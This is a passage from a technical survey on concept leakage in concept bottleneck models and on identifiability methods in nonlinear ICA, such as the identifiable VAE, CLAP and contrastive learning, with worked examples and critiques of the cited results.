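They train one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and learned values together. The reduction in average log-loss from the first to the second estimates the leakage. They tested this method on artificial concept values with 30 levels of leakage, set by how many input features leaked. The estimates generally fell as fewer features leaked, most reliably when the classifiers were boosted decision trees. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

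This measure cannot detect leakage when the true concepts fully determine the answer, because H(Y|C) is then 0 and the measure must be 0 too. The true concepts did fully determine the answer in the 3D scenes, so the measure would have been 0 even for the model whose accuracy fell to 33%.

A low CTL score can mislead as well. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.0017 for an energy-based bottleneck and 0.0523 for a standard one. The energy-based model, which rates how well images, concepts and answers fit together, had a CTL near zero because it predicted the answer from the image and bypassed its concepts. A user therefore needs to check both what the concept values contain and whether the prediction depends on them.

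### What causes leakage

The digit experiment shows that continuous values are enough to let a labelled factor carry other information. Parisini and colleagues found that models leaked more of this information when they passed on logits, the unbounded scores from which the logistic function computes probabilities, than when they passed on the probabilities themselves. Giving the concept loss more weight also reduced leakage less in the logit models.

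In jointly trained models, leakage fell as the concept-loss weight λ rose, but it levelled off above zero. When λ exceeded about 10, the models often learned the task poorly.

When a concept list omits information the task needs, training can reward a model for carrying that information in its labelled concepts, which is called leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent quantities and trained models to predict whether at least two were positive. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random case where the answer is yes above a random case where it is no. A network given the true signs of only two quantities reached 0.875. A jointly trained bottleneck with labels for the same two reached 0.999, and each of its two units predicted the sign of the third quantity with an AUC of about 0.75. When Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from five data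 sets, leakage increased in 14 of 15 combinations of data set and λ.

A task layer that is too simple has a similar effect, because the concept network then computes part of the task. In seven of nine comparisons, Parisini and colleagues found more leakage when they used a linear task layer for a task it could not compute.

Leakage is more likely between correlated concepts. If the "cow" value also contains evidence of mountains, the task layer can use that evidence when the "mountain" value is wrong. But when a user corrects "mountain", the old evidence remains in "cow".

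Adding unlabelled units for the missing information does not reliably keep other information out of the labelled ones. In the experiment with three quantities, an extra unit did not consistently encode the missing one, and it sometimes contained information about the labelled two. Espinosa Zarlenga counts a side channel as leakage, while Kalampalikis and colleagues treat the extra accuracy it provides as legitimate.

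### Remedies and their cost in accuracy

The simplest remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to the task layer. The raven and the crow then both have the value 1, so the task layer can't tell them apart. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on synthetic data whose concepts had no bearing on the task. The ordinary model was still highly accurate, but the version with binary concepts fell to about 50%, as it should without relevant concepts.

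Binary concepts can still leak information when there are many of them, because many yes-or-no answers together can identify an image quite precisely. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random binary concepts contained more information about the digits than one might expect. Parisini and colleagues measured almost no leakage in binary models, but their scores measure concepts singly and in pairs, so they could miss information spread across many concepts.

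Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, attribute this extra information to the training objective. The concept loss requires each unit to contain everything about its concept but does not prevent it from containing more. A unit could even encode the whole image and still satisfy the loss.

Their remedy is an information bottleneck, a penalty on whatever a unit contains beyond its concept. For each concept they add

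γ · KL(p(zⱼ|x) ‖ q(zⱼ|cⱼ))

where zⱼ is the unit's value, γ sets the strength of the penalty, and q is a distribution that depends only on the true concept. For yes-or-no concepts, q is a Gaussian centred on 3 if the concept is present and on −3 if it is absent. Minimising the penalty pulls all images with the same label towards the same value. The encoder also adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. On the logit scale, the outputs 0.74 and 0.71 are 1.05 and 0.90, so noise of that size would swamp the difference.

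To test for leakage, Almudévar and colleagues withheld the labels for some task-relevant factors. They measured what share of the uncertainty about those factors the concept units removed, beyond what the labelled concepts revealed. The table compares a standard bottleneck, a binary one that predicts its concepts in sequence, and one with a strong penalty.

| Data | Leakage, standard | Leakage, strong penalty | Task accuracy, standard | Task accuracy, binary | Task accuracy, strong penalty |
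|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| 3D shapes | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 29.7% | 30.1% |
| Everyday objects | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 68.9% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 75.5% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 89.9% | 88.7% |

On the robot arm and the 3D shapes, both remedies lowered accuracy by about 70 to 76 percentage points. The labelled concepts predict the answer poorly there, so nearly all the standard model's success came from leakage. Almudévar and colleagues argue that such a loss should not count against their method. But on the photographs of everyday objects, the strong penalty removed hardly any leakage and still lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. Concept accuracy changed little on any data set.

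The standard units also contained information irrelevant to the task. On the 3D shapes, where the task is to name the shape, they removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the viewing angle. Even the mildest penalty eliminated this information. Definitions of leakage based on the task answer do not count it, but it can still mislead someone who assumes a unit represents only one concept.

Kalampalikis and colleagues instead restrict which concepts can influence which answers. On the clothing images with an incomplete concept list, a perfect classifier using only the true concepts would be 60% accurate. A standard bottleneck reached 91.19%, so at least 31 points came from leakage. The structured model without a side channel reached 57.10%. Restricting only the links among concepts left accuracy at 90.28%, but restricting the links from concepts to classes was enough to bring it below 60%.

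Despite that result, the value for "tops" could in principle still distinguish a shirt from a pullover, just as the plumage value distinguished ravens from crows. A model below the 60% limit may also leak information without gaining enough accuracy for this test to detect it.

With a side channel, the structured model recovered to 92.43%. To limit its reliance on the channel, Kalampalikis and colleagues switched the whole channel off at random during training. The more often they did so, the more accuracy improved when they later corrected concepts.

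### The case for allowing leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga starts from the fact that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage has to be less accurate.

The paper calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localisation. Sufficiency requires I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C), where X is the image and R is the part of the representation that concept correction leaves unchanged. R must therefore contain all the task-relevant information in the image that the labels omit. Localisation requires the task-relevant information about each labelled concept to be in the part that a correction changes. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds L_int, the task loss computed after replacing every predicted concept with its true value.

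The main test used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. A model with 500 unlabelled units and L_int identified 73.31% of the birds, compared with 47.61% for an independently trained bottleneck. It predicted the concepts about equally well and also improved with corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five units with the largest task-layer weights for each species. On average, the model shared 4.31 of the five with the independent bottleneck. Two independent bottlenecks with different seeds shared 4.45, while a model with the unlabelled units but without L_int shared only 2.01 with the independent bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the leaky model uses the concepts in much the same way as the independent bottleneck, and that claims about lost interpretability cannot be tested until their proponents define interpretability.

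The gain in accuracy is clear, but the comparison of weights is weaker evidence than it seems. The independent bottleneck had the same 22 concepts and was 26 points less accurate, so most of the gain must have come through the 500 unlabelled units, whose small weights can add up to a large effect. Someone reading the concept values can't reconstruct that part of the prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions. But in a binary bottleneck, the concept values determine the prediction, even if it is wrong.

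Parisini and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from incomplete concept lists. They conclude that a task does not suit a concept-based model if even a flexible classifier cannot do it from the true concepts and no more labels are available. Their example is a system that recommends cancer treatment from features of a biopsy, such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those features do not record. If the model encodes the spread in its value for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade also alters the evidence of spread. Localisation would prevent that error by keeping the evidence elsewhere, but the doctor still could not see or check it.

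A model can respond well to corrections of a concept without having learned what the concept means. Parisini and colleagues tested concept embedding models on five data sets. On two of them, the vector for a concept's correct state contained more information about the answer than the vector for its wrong state. A correction can then improve the prediction by switching to the more informative vector.

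### Correcting only some of the concepts

L_int covers the case where someone corrects every concept, but few users would check hundreds of them. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, examine what happens when users correct only some of the concepts.

Suppose a knee has a true severity of 2, and a model predicts severity by adding its value for bone spurs to the output of an unlabelled unit. The model misses a spur and sets the spur value to 0 instead of 1, but the unlabelled unit has learned to compensate and outputs 2 instead of 1, so the total is correct. Correcting the spur value to 1 raises the total to 3, because the unlabelled unit still outputs 2.

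Verghese and colleagues prove that such harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. In an earlier paper, Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledged that the two conditions alone do not guarantee useful corrections, because a correction's usefulness also depends on the task layer.

The team then trained models with unlabelled units on the birds, using 80 different lists of 50 concepts, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With L_int, correcting all 50 slightly reduced the average task loss, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss was at some point higher than with no corrections. Adding a penalty for any single correction that increases the loss lowered this share to 51.4%, and task accuracy stayed at about 78%. The increases were small, with the largest in each order averaging 0.0054 with L_int and 0.0004 with the extra penalty.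 Without either term, correcting all 50 concepts raised the task loss by 0.0198.

The defence of leakage is therefore convincing for a user who needs accurate predictions from an incomplete list of concepts and can check nearly all of them. For an expert who corrects only a few, the defence depends on training that includes partial corrections, and even then some of them do harm. The defence does not apply to someone who wants to audit the reasons for a decision or learn about the world from the model. Mahinpei and colleagues warn, for instance, that a learned value for "increased tremors" may predict Parkinson's disease well even if tremors themselves do not. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may help a model exploit accidental patterns in its training data, but regards this as a problem of neural networks in general and does not try to rebut it.

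## Conditioning the factors on a label or an environment

Training a factor to predict a concept label does not limit what else the factor contains. A model can also use a recorded label to condition the distribution from which the factors are drawn. The label then doesn't have to describe a concept. It can be a class, a time segment or the hospital that took a scan, as long as the factors' distribution depends on it. Researchers call such a label an auxiliary variable and write it as u.

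Suppose two factories made the objects in the running example, and u records which factory made each object. In factory A, size and brightness are independent and both have variance 1. Factory B makes a wider range of sizes, so size has variance 4 there, while brightness still has variance 1. The same camera photographs all the objects, so the mixing function does not change.

As before, a model cannot use images from factory A to distinguish size and brightness from the factors rotated by 45 degrees, r₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and r₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. In factory B, however, r₁ and r₂ each have variance 2.5 and their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so their correlation is 0.6. A model whose factors must be independent within each factory therefore cannot use r₁ and r₂. Rotating the original axes by any angle θ gives a covariance of size 1.5 |sin 2θ|. This is 0 only at multiples of 90 degrees, where the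 factors merely swap places or change sign. The earlier pebbles and lamps example worked the same way, except that the model had to discover the two groups itself.

### The identifiable VAE

Khemakhem and colleagues built this idea into a VAE, which they call the identifiable VAE or iVAE. Its model of the data is

p(x, z|u) = p(x|z) p(z|u), with x = f(z) + ε

where ε is noise that does not depend on the factors. Only the prior contains u. A factory can change which sizes and brightnesses occur, but not how they produce an image.

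The prior treats the n factors as independent once u is known:

p(z|u) = Πᵢ [Qᵢ(zᵢ)/Zᵢ(u)] exp(Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u))

This is an exponential family, a form that covers most standard distributions. Each factor has k fixed functions Tᵢⱼ, called sufficient statistics, and k coefficients λᵢⱼ(u), which a network or a look-up table computes from u. Qᵢ does not depend on u, and Zᵢ(u) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a Gaussian with mean m and variance s², k = 2, the statistics are z and z², and their coefficients are m/s² and −1/(2s²). The coefficients for size are 0 and −1/2 in factory A and 0 and −1/8 in factory B.

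Training maximises the usual lower bound, with u added to the encoder and the prior:

log p(x|u) ≥ E_q(z|x,u)[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x,u) ‖ p(z|u))

Khemakhem and colleagues show that, without noise, the average log-likelihood equals −TC(z|u) − H(x|u). The second term depends only on the data, so the objective penalises a rotation through the first. TC(z|u) is the total correlation, which measures how far the learned factors are from being independent given u. For r₁ and r₂ in factory B it is −½ log(1 − 0.6²) = 0.22 in natural-log units. The rotated model's average log-likelihood per image from that factory is therefore 0.22 lower than that of the model with size and brightness, whose total correlation is zero.

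### What the theorem requires

The main theorem concerns two models that give the same distribution of images for every value of u. If z and z̃ are the factors that the two models assign to an image, then

T(z) = A T̃(z̃) + c

where T and T̃ list the nk statistics of each model, A is an invertible matrix and c is a vector. The derivation explains why conditioning helps. Without noise, log p(x|u) is a sum of several terms, and one of them describes how the unknown function f stretches and squeezes space. That term is the same for every u, so it cancels when one subtracts the log-probability under a baseline value u₀:

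log p(x|u) − log p(x|u₀) = Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ)[λᵢⱼ(u) − λᵢⱼ(u₀)] + constant

The data determine the left-hand side, so both models must agree on it. Each value of u beyond the baseline adds one linear equation for the nk unknown statistics, so the theorem needs nk + 1 values in total. If two Gaussian factors change in both mean and variance, the unknowns are z₁, z₁², z₂ and z₂², and the theorem needs five factories. If the means stay at 0 and only the variances change, three are enough. Two factories were enough to exclude every rotation in the first example, but the theorem must also exclude nonlinear mixtures.

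These values of u must also make the equations linearly independent. If the variances of size and brightness are always equal, at (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and so on, r₁ and r₂ stay independent in every factory, however many there are. Khemakhem and colleagues point out that the condition almost surely holds if the coefficients vary randomly and independently. Even then, ten class labels can identify at most four Gaussian factors with changing means and variances, because five factors would require eleven labels.

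The other conditions are milder. The mixing function must be one-to-one, so that two different combinations of factors never give the same image. A lamp hidden behind a box would violate this, because its brightness could change without changing the image. The statistics must be differentiable, and none may be a linear combination of the others. Finally, the noise must not erase information about the distribution of noise-free images. This means the Fourier transform of the noise distribution may be zero only on a negligible set, as it is for Gaussian noise.

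The theorem allows A to mix the statistics of different factors. Two other theorems rule out this mixing under slightly stronger smoothness conditions. One applies when each factor has at least two statistics. For Gaussian factors whose means and variances both change, it leaves only order, scale and shift undetermined, because z and z² must both be linear combinations of z̃ and z̃². The other applies when each factor has a single statistic that both rises and falls, such as z². With two factors, the earlier theorem gives an equation like z₁² = a z̃₁² + b z̃₂² + c. The left-hand side reaches its minimum along a line, where z₁ = 0. If a and b were both non-zero, the right-hand side could have a minimum only at a single point, so one of them must be zero.

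These results describe models that fit the data perfectly. To show that VAE training finds such a model, Khemakhem and colleagues also assume unlimited data and an encoder flexible enough to represent the exact distribution of the factors given the image and u. The Gaussian encoders used in practice generally only approximate that distribution.

### When only the means change

Suppose instead that three factories all make objects with variance 1 in size and brightness, but with different averages: (0, 0) in the first, (2, 0) in the second and (0, 2) in the third. The rotated factors r₁ and r₂ then have averages of (0, 0), (1.41, 1.41) and (1.41, −1.41). The rotated factors still have variance 1 and are independent in every factory, so a conditional prior can describe them as well as it describes size and brightness by adjusting its means.

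More factories would not help, because a round Gaussian cloud stays round when rotated, wherever its centre lies. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that in this case A cannot be reduced to a reordering, so the model recovers size and brightness only as linear mixtures of the two. Someone who plans to use class labels as u should therefore check whether the classes differ in spread as well as in their averages.

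### Tests of the identifiable VAE

The main experiments used simulated time series divided into segments of 1,000 samples, with the segment number as u. Each factor was Gaussian with mean 0 and a variance drawn at random between 0.5 and 3 for each segment. The observed data were these factors mixed by a random four-layer neural network, plus a little noise. With five factors and 40 segments, the identifiable VAE reached an MCC above 0.95. An ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a related model with a separate penalty on dependence all recovered the factors poorly, and their disadvantage grew with the number of factors.

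The simulation was designed to meet the theorem's assumptions, and it had more than the six segments that five changing variances require. It therefore shows that VAE training can find the solution the theorem describes, but not that real data satisfy the assumptions.

Khemakhem and colleagues also found that, unlike in the 12,000-model study, a higher training bound correlated with better recovery of the true factors across training settings. The bound was also useful for choosing the number of factors. For 80-dimensional data generated from 15 factors, it stopped improving sharply at about 15 model factors.

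The team tested the method on real data, using brain scans of one man on 84 successive days, with the day as u. They recovered the independent disturbances behind the activity of six brain regions, then used independence tests to infer which regions influence which. Some inferred arrows contradicted known anatomy, but all of these corresponded to indirect effects. The result is plausible, though nobody knows the true factors behind such scans.

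The published paper also claimed that the theorem covers discrete data, such as images with only black and white pixels. The researchers later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim. A finite set of binary pixels has only finitely many possible values, so continuous factors cannot map to it one-to-one. In a simulation with 100 discrete measurements and ten factors, the identifiable VAE still did better than an ordinary VAE, so the researchers suspected that a different proof may exist.

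### Predicting the label and conditioning on it

The encoder of the identifiable VAE takes u as an input, which is a problem if u is the diagnosis the model is meant to predict. Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022) address this in *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders* by training two VAEs together, a method they call CLAP, for concept learning and prediction.

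The method assumes that the labels y, such as diseases, affect some "core" factors in an image, such as heart shape. Given the labels, the core factors are independent Gaussians whose means and variances depend on y. The remaining "style" factors, such as scanner characteristics, have the same distribution for all labels.

The first VAE takes only the image, and a linear classifier predicts y from its core factors. On its own, this model can predict y equally well from any invertible linear mixture of those factors. For example, a classifier score of 2z₁ + z₂ equals 2.12r₁ + 0.71r₂ in the rotated factors for every image, and the decoder can undo the rotation. The prior is a mixture of Gaussians with independent core factors in each component, which might exclude some mixtures of the factors, as Kivva and colleagues' theorem suggests. This prior was not enough in the experiments. When the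 team trained this VAE alone, changing one learned factor altered several properties of the image at once.

The second VAE receives y as well as the image and has the prior p(z|y), like an identifiable VAE. The two have separate encoders for the core factors but a single decoder, and training maximises

L_p + L_cl − λρ

where L_p is the bound on log p(x, y) from the first VAE and L_cl the bound on log p(x|y) from the second. Since the decoder determines which image each combination of factors produces, both encoders have to express an image in the same factors. At test time, the user keeps only the first VAE, which needs no label. The penalty ρ counts the factors in use, so a designer can start with too many. It also encourages the model to use the same factors for drawing the image and for predicting the label.

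Taeb and colleagues state that two label values can be enough for any number of core factors if the ratio of a factor's variances under the two values differs from factor to factor and is never 1. Their proof wrongly assumes that a continuous one-to-one map that turns Gaussians into Gaussians must be linear. Rotating each point by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre is nonlinear, yet it preserves a standard Gaussian. This error affects the result because two label values reveal only one combination of the factors, such as az₁² + bz₂². A map can move points along the curves where this combination is constant, mixing the factors while leaving both distributions unchanged. The number of label values required by Khemakhem and colleagues' theorem is a safer guide.

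The team tested CLAP on three sets of images of objects, using three or four yes-or-no labels they had made up from known factors. One label, for example, was "yes" if an object was below a certain size and its hue was above a certain value. The model predicted the labels with over 99% accuracy. To judge the learned factors, the researchers changed one at a time and looked at the decoded images. Each factor appeared to control one property, such as size or shape. The factors were less well separated when the model was trained with only one label.

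They did not report an MCC for these tests, and they chose the training settings by looking at the same kind of images. The labels also broke the independence assumption. If the answer to the example above is "no" for a small object, its hue must be low, so size and hue depend on each other given the label. The apparent success suggests that the method tolerates some violations, but judging the images by eye can miss partial mixing.

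On chest X-rays with 14 disease labels, CLAP was 90.3% accurate and CCVAE, an earlier VAE, was 89.8% accurate. These accuracies are little evidence of diagnostic skill, because most patients have few of the 14 diseases and a model that always predicted "no" would also score well. In CLAP's decoded images, heart shape and lung shape changed separately, whereas in CCVAE's they changed together. Lung shape had more weight in predicting lung infiltration than in predicting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. A doctor might hope for both patterns, but the researchers could not check them without knowing the true factors.

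### Factors that depend on one another

All of these models assume that the factors are independent once u is known. If larger lamps hold stronger bulbs in every factory, that is false. Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020), in *ICE-BeeM*, replace the separate terms Qᵢ(zᵢ) in the prior with one function μ of all the factors together:

p(z|u) = μ(z) exp(Σᵢ Tᵢ(zᵢ)·λᵢ(u) − Γ(u))

where Γ(u) again makes the probabilities add up to 1. The function μ can describe any dependence between the factors, but it must be the same for every u. It therefore cancels in the subtraction that proved the earlier theorem, and the true factors can still be separated.

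For Gaussian factors, this means that only the diagonal of the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix, may change with u. Suppose this matrix has rows (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1) in factory A, and (2, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1) in factory B. The correlation between size and brightness is 0.50 in A and 0.35 in B, but the off-diagonal entry is −0.5 in both. For the rotated factors r₁ and r₂, the off-diagonal entry is 0 in A and 0.5 in B, so the prior excludes them. The prior also excludes the true factors if their off-diagonal entry changes between factories, for example if one factory fits stronger bulbs to larger lamps and another does not.

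Khemakhem and colleagues estimate the factors with an energy-based model, in which a network assigns each image an energy, a number that is lower for more probable images. Their energy is the dot product φ(x)·ψ(u) of two networks' outputs, one computed from the image and one from u. If φ has d features, d + 1 suitable values of u determine it up to a linear mixture. Requiring the features to be non-negative removes the mixture. Adding the square of each feature to the energy also removes it, but requires 2d + 1 suitable values of u.

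In simulations with five factors, the model performed about as well as the identifiable VAE when the factors were independent given u, and better when they were dependent, especially with a deep mixing network. On photographs and handwritten digits, with the class as u, the features agreed more closely across 20 training runs than those of a model without u, but this is evidence only of stability. Because u has only ten values here, the theorem can cover at most nine features.

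Khemakhem and colleagues then trained on eight classes of clothing images and used the features to tell the remaining two classes apart. Accuracy was 77.1% with the class as u and 56.3% without it. On small photographs, it was 64.4% with the class and 51.9% without. They attribute the gain to identifiability, but only the conditional model received class labels in training, and those labels could have improved its features even if they were not identifiable.

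*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) allows the dependence between factors to change as well. The goal is a classifier that still works in new environments. A network trained on cows in pastures and camels in deserts, for instance, may fail on a cow at the beach because it relies on the background. The method first recovers the factors with an extended identifiable VAE, in which u combines the label and environment. It then looks for the factors that directly cause the label, using the fact that two causes of the same outcome become more dependent once the outcome is known. Finally, it trains a predictor on those factors alone.

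Their prior adds the outputs of a neural network to the statistics of the individual factors, so it can represent complicated dependence that differs between environments. The theorem needs one more value of u than the total number of statistics, counting all the network's outputs. This flexibility weakens the guarantee in practice. If the true factors are Gaussian with variances that change with u, the rotated factors have a correlation that also changes with u. Representing that correlation requires a term r₁r₂, which a network of this type cannot reproduce exactly but can approximate as closely as one likes. An identifiability theorem is therefore still possible, but with a finite number of images, the true and rotated factors might fit almost equally well.

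In one test, Lu and colleagues generated a cause, an outcome equal to it, and a noisy effect of the outcome, then mixed the cause and effect into ten measurements. The effect was much noisier in the test environment than in training. With nonlinear mixing, their method had a mean squared error of 28 in the test environment, compared with 221 for ordinary training and 1,175 for their method with an ordinary VAE in place of the conditional one. Conditioning clearly helped, but always guessing the outcome's average would have given an error equal to its variance, which was only 1. With linear mixing, the method's error was about 1, no better than that guess, and ordinary training had an error of 0. Since this test had only one cause, the researchers left out the neural-network part of the prior, so the test provides no evidence about dependent factors.

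CausalVAE, which Mengyue Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes the causal graph part of the model. One layer computes the factors z from independent disturbances n as z = Aᵀz + n, where a non-zero entry Aᵢⱼ represents an arrow from factor i to factor j. If size (z₁) affects brightness (z₂) with weight 0.8, then z₁ = n₁ and z₂ = 0.8z₁ + n₂. Training fits A together with the encoder and decoder. Here u consists of a concept label for every factor, so the factors have names, but someone has to choose and label all the concepts in the graph.

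### Separated factors still lack names

In the other models, u can separate the factors without identifying what any of them represents. The record "factory B" does not refer to size, and "day 37" of a series of brain scans does not refer to a property of the brain. The theorems also do not determine the order of the factors or, usually, their direction, so high values of a factor may represent small objects.

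The separated factors may also differ from the ones people would choose. Suppose factory B had instead started making premium lamps, which are large and bright, and budget lamps, which are small and dim. The variance of r₁ might then rise from 1 to 4 while that of r₂ stayed at 1. Size and brightness would now have a covariance of 1.5 in factory B, so the model's factors would be r₁ and r₂ instead. A sales manager might recognise r₁ as the grade of the lamp, but no single factor would represent size.

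Even when a label names a concept, no factor has to represent it, whereas in a concept bottleneck one unit has to predict it. For example, if u records whether an object is a lamp or a pebble, it can change the distributions of size, brightness and every other factor. In CLAP, the disease labels did not contain the names "heart shape" and "lung shape", so people chose them after training by looking at the decoded images.

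## Contrastive learning across environments and pairs

Contrastive learning trains a network on comparisons between examples, without modeling how the factors produce an image, which the identifiable VAE has to do. Two contrastive tasks can recover factors. In the first, the network predicts which environment an example came from. In the second, it matches related examples, such as two photographs of the same object.

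### Why telling environments apart reveals factors

Take the two factories again, with all averages at 0 and only the variance of size differing, from 1 in factory A to 4 in factory B. A network receives equally many images from each factory and estimates the probability that an image x came from B. By Bayes' rule, the best estimate is p_B(x)/(p_A(x) + p_B(x)), so the log-odds of the best classifier are

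log [P(B|x)/P(A|x)] = log p_B(x) − log p_A(x)

A classifier trained with cross-entropy therefore approximates the log ratio of two image densities without computing either density.

Each density depends on the unknown mixing function f, but their ratio does not, for the same reason as in the proof for the identifiable VAE. Suppose an image has as many measurements as there are factors, and let g be the inverse of f, so that z = g(x). The change-of-variables formula accounts for the way f stretches and squeezes space:

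log p_B(x) = log p_B(z) + log |det J_g(x)|

where J_g, the Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives of g. Since the same camera photographs all the objects, the formula for factory A has the same last term, and subtraction removes it:

log p_B(x) − log p_A(x) = log p_B(z) − log p_A(z)

Only the factors remain on the right. Brightness has the same distribution in both factories, so it cancels as well. For size, the log densities are −z₁²/8 − ln 2 − ½ ln 2π in factory B and −z₁²/2 − ½ ln 2π in factory A. Their difference is

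3z₁²/8 − ln 2

The log-odds for factory B are −0.69 for an object of average size, a probability of 1/3, and 0.81 for an object two units from the average, a probability of 0.69. The best classifier guesses B whenever the size is more than 1.36 units from the average, and it is right only 66% of the time. Its output is still an exact function of size and does not vary with brightness. But because the function squares the difference from the average, an object two units larger than average gets the same score as one two units smaller.

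### Time-contrastive learning

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, based a method for time series on this result. They cut the series into numbered segments and train a network to predict which segment each data point came from. The network's last hidden layer outputs features h(x), and each segment τ has a linear score w_τᵀh(x) + b_τ. After training, they discard the scores and keep the features.

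With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, each score equals the log ratio between that segment and the first, up to a constant. If every factor has one changing statistic q(zᵢ), such as −zᵢ²/2 for a Gaussian whose variance changes, then

Σᵢ [λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1)] q(zᵢ) = w_τᵀh(x) + constant

where λᵢ(τ) is the coefficient of factor i in segment τ. Suppose a third factory, C, makes objects with variance 1 in size and 4 in brightness. The log ratio of C to A is 3z₂²/8 − ln 2. To produce the scores for both B and C, two hidden units must together contain z₁² and z₂², but they may contain them as mixtures such as z₁² + z₂² and z₁² − z₂². In general, n factors need at least n + 1 suitable segments, as in the theorem for the identifiable VAE.

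Linear ICA can then undo the mixture, because the squares are independent and non-Gaussian. In principle, we can also recover the lost signs. The images of objects with exactly average size form a surface that divides the other images into two groups, so we can assign a plus sign to one group and a minus sign to the other. Hyvärinen and Morioka warn that this last step may be very difficult in practice.

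The experiment used 20 simulated factors mixed by random neural networks. Time-contrastive learning recovered the factors' statistics reasonably well, while a linear method, a kernel method and an autoencoder failed once the mixing was nonlinear. Recovery improved with more time segments and got worse with deeper mixing networks.

The team also trained on magnetic recordings of brain activity from nine volunteers at rest, cut into 12.5-second segments. They used the learned features to classify recordings from other sessions by whether the volunteer was receiving sounds, images, touch or no stimulus. The features gave higher accuracy than competing methods' features, which shows that they were useful but not that they were the true factors. Each volunteer and session needed a separate final classifier, because a network trained to distinguish all segments of all sessions mainly learned recording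 artefacts. If such artefacts change the mixing function between sessions, the Jacobians no longer cancel.

### From segments to any auxiliary variable

*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) extends the method from numbered segments to other auxiliary variables u, including continuous ones, such as the time, the previous measurement or the sound that accompanies an image. The network receives an example x with a value of u and classifies that value as the true one or one shuffled in from another example. In the factory example, it would distinguish correctly labelled photographs from photographs with a random factory label. The log-odds of the best classifier are log p(x|u) − log p(x), and the Jacobian cancels again.

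Hyvärinen and colleagues restrict the score to a sum in which each term uses only one feature:

s(x, u) = Σᵢ ψᵢ(hᵢ(x), u)

This restriction excludes the rotated factors r₁ and r₂. Since z₁ = (r₁ + r₂)/√2, the log ratio contains z₁² = ½r₁² + r₁r₂ + ½r₂². The product r₁r₂ cannot equal a function of r₁ plus a function of r₂. If factory B had instead changed only the average size, from 0 to 2, the log ratio would be 2z₁ − 2 = √2r₁ + √2r₂ − 2. This has no r₁r₂ term, so the rotation would remain possible, just as it does for an identifiable VAE when only the means change.

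The general proof differentiates the score with respect to two different features. The result is zero because no term contains both. Writing this derivative in terms of the true factors gives one equation for each value of u, with two unknowns for every factor zᵢ. These are the product of the factor's slopes with respect to the two features and its mixed second derivative. Subtracting the equation for a baseline value of u removes the terms that do not depend on u. If u changes the distributions in sufficiently varied ways, the equations for another 2n values of u force all 2n unknowns to be zero. Since the product of slopes is zero, zᵢ cannot vary with both features at once.

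The theorem therefore needs 2n + 1 values of u, or five factories for two factors, and recovers each factor up to an invertible function of its own. It also requires the features to be smooth and jointly invertible, but the factors' distributions need not belong to an exponential family. The theorem does not cover factors with only one changing statistic, such as zero-mean Gaussians whose variances change. A second theorem covers these, but leaves the same linear mixture as time-contrastive learning. In simulations with five factors, the two methods performed about equally well.

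The auxiliary variable u also has to come from outside the image. Suppose u were the total light in the photograph. Among photographs with the same total light, larger objects would have to be dimmer, so size and brightness would depend on each other given u, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

### When one easy clue is enough

In theory, the best classifier has to output the exact log ratio. In practice, a network can classify nearly every example correctly without doing so. Suppose that the average brightness is 0 in factory A and 10 in factory B, while the variance of size differs as before. The log ratio becomes

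10z₂ − 50 + 3z₁²/8 − ln 2

For a typical object from factory A, the brightness terms come to about −50, so adding or omitting the size terms barely changes the loss. Size would matter only for objects with a brightness near 5, and fewer than one in three million objects from either factory reach that brightness. Training on a finite dataset would therefore do almost nothing to make the network represent size.

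Khemakhem and colleagues tested this case with simulated data in which a single measured variable was enough to identify the segment. Time-contrastive learning classified the segments very accurately but failed to recover the factors. The identifiable VAE recovered them because it is trained to model all the measurements. On ordinary simulated data, where no single variable was sufficient, the identifiable VAE was only slightly better than time-contrastive learning. Together with the earlier example, where low accuracy was no evidence of failure, this result shows that a network's accuracy at telling environments apart does not indicate whether it has separated the factors.

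### How much data is needed

*On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Lyu and Fu, 2022) provided the first analysis of generalized contrastive learning that does not assume unlimited data. Lyu and Fu bound the gap between a classifier trained on N examples and the best possible one, then use numerical differentiation to convert this gap into a bound on how mixed the features remain. The bound shrinks as N grows and also depends on the network's complexity. A more complex network can approximate the log ratio better but needs more examples to do so reliably.

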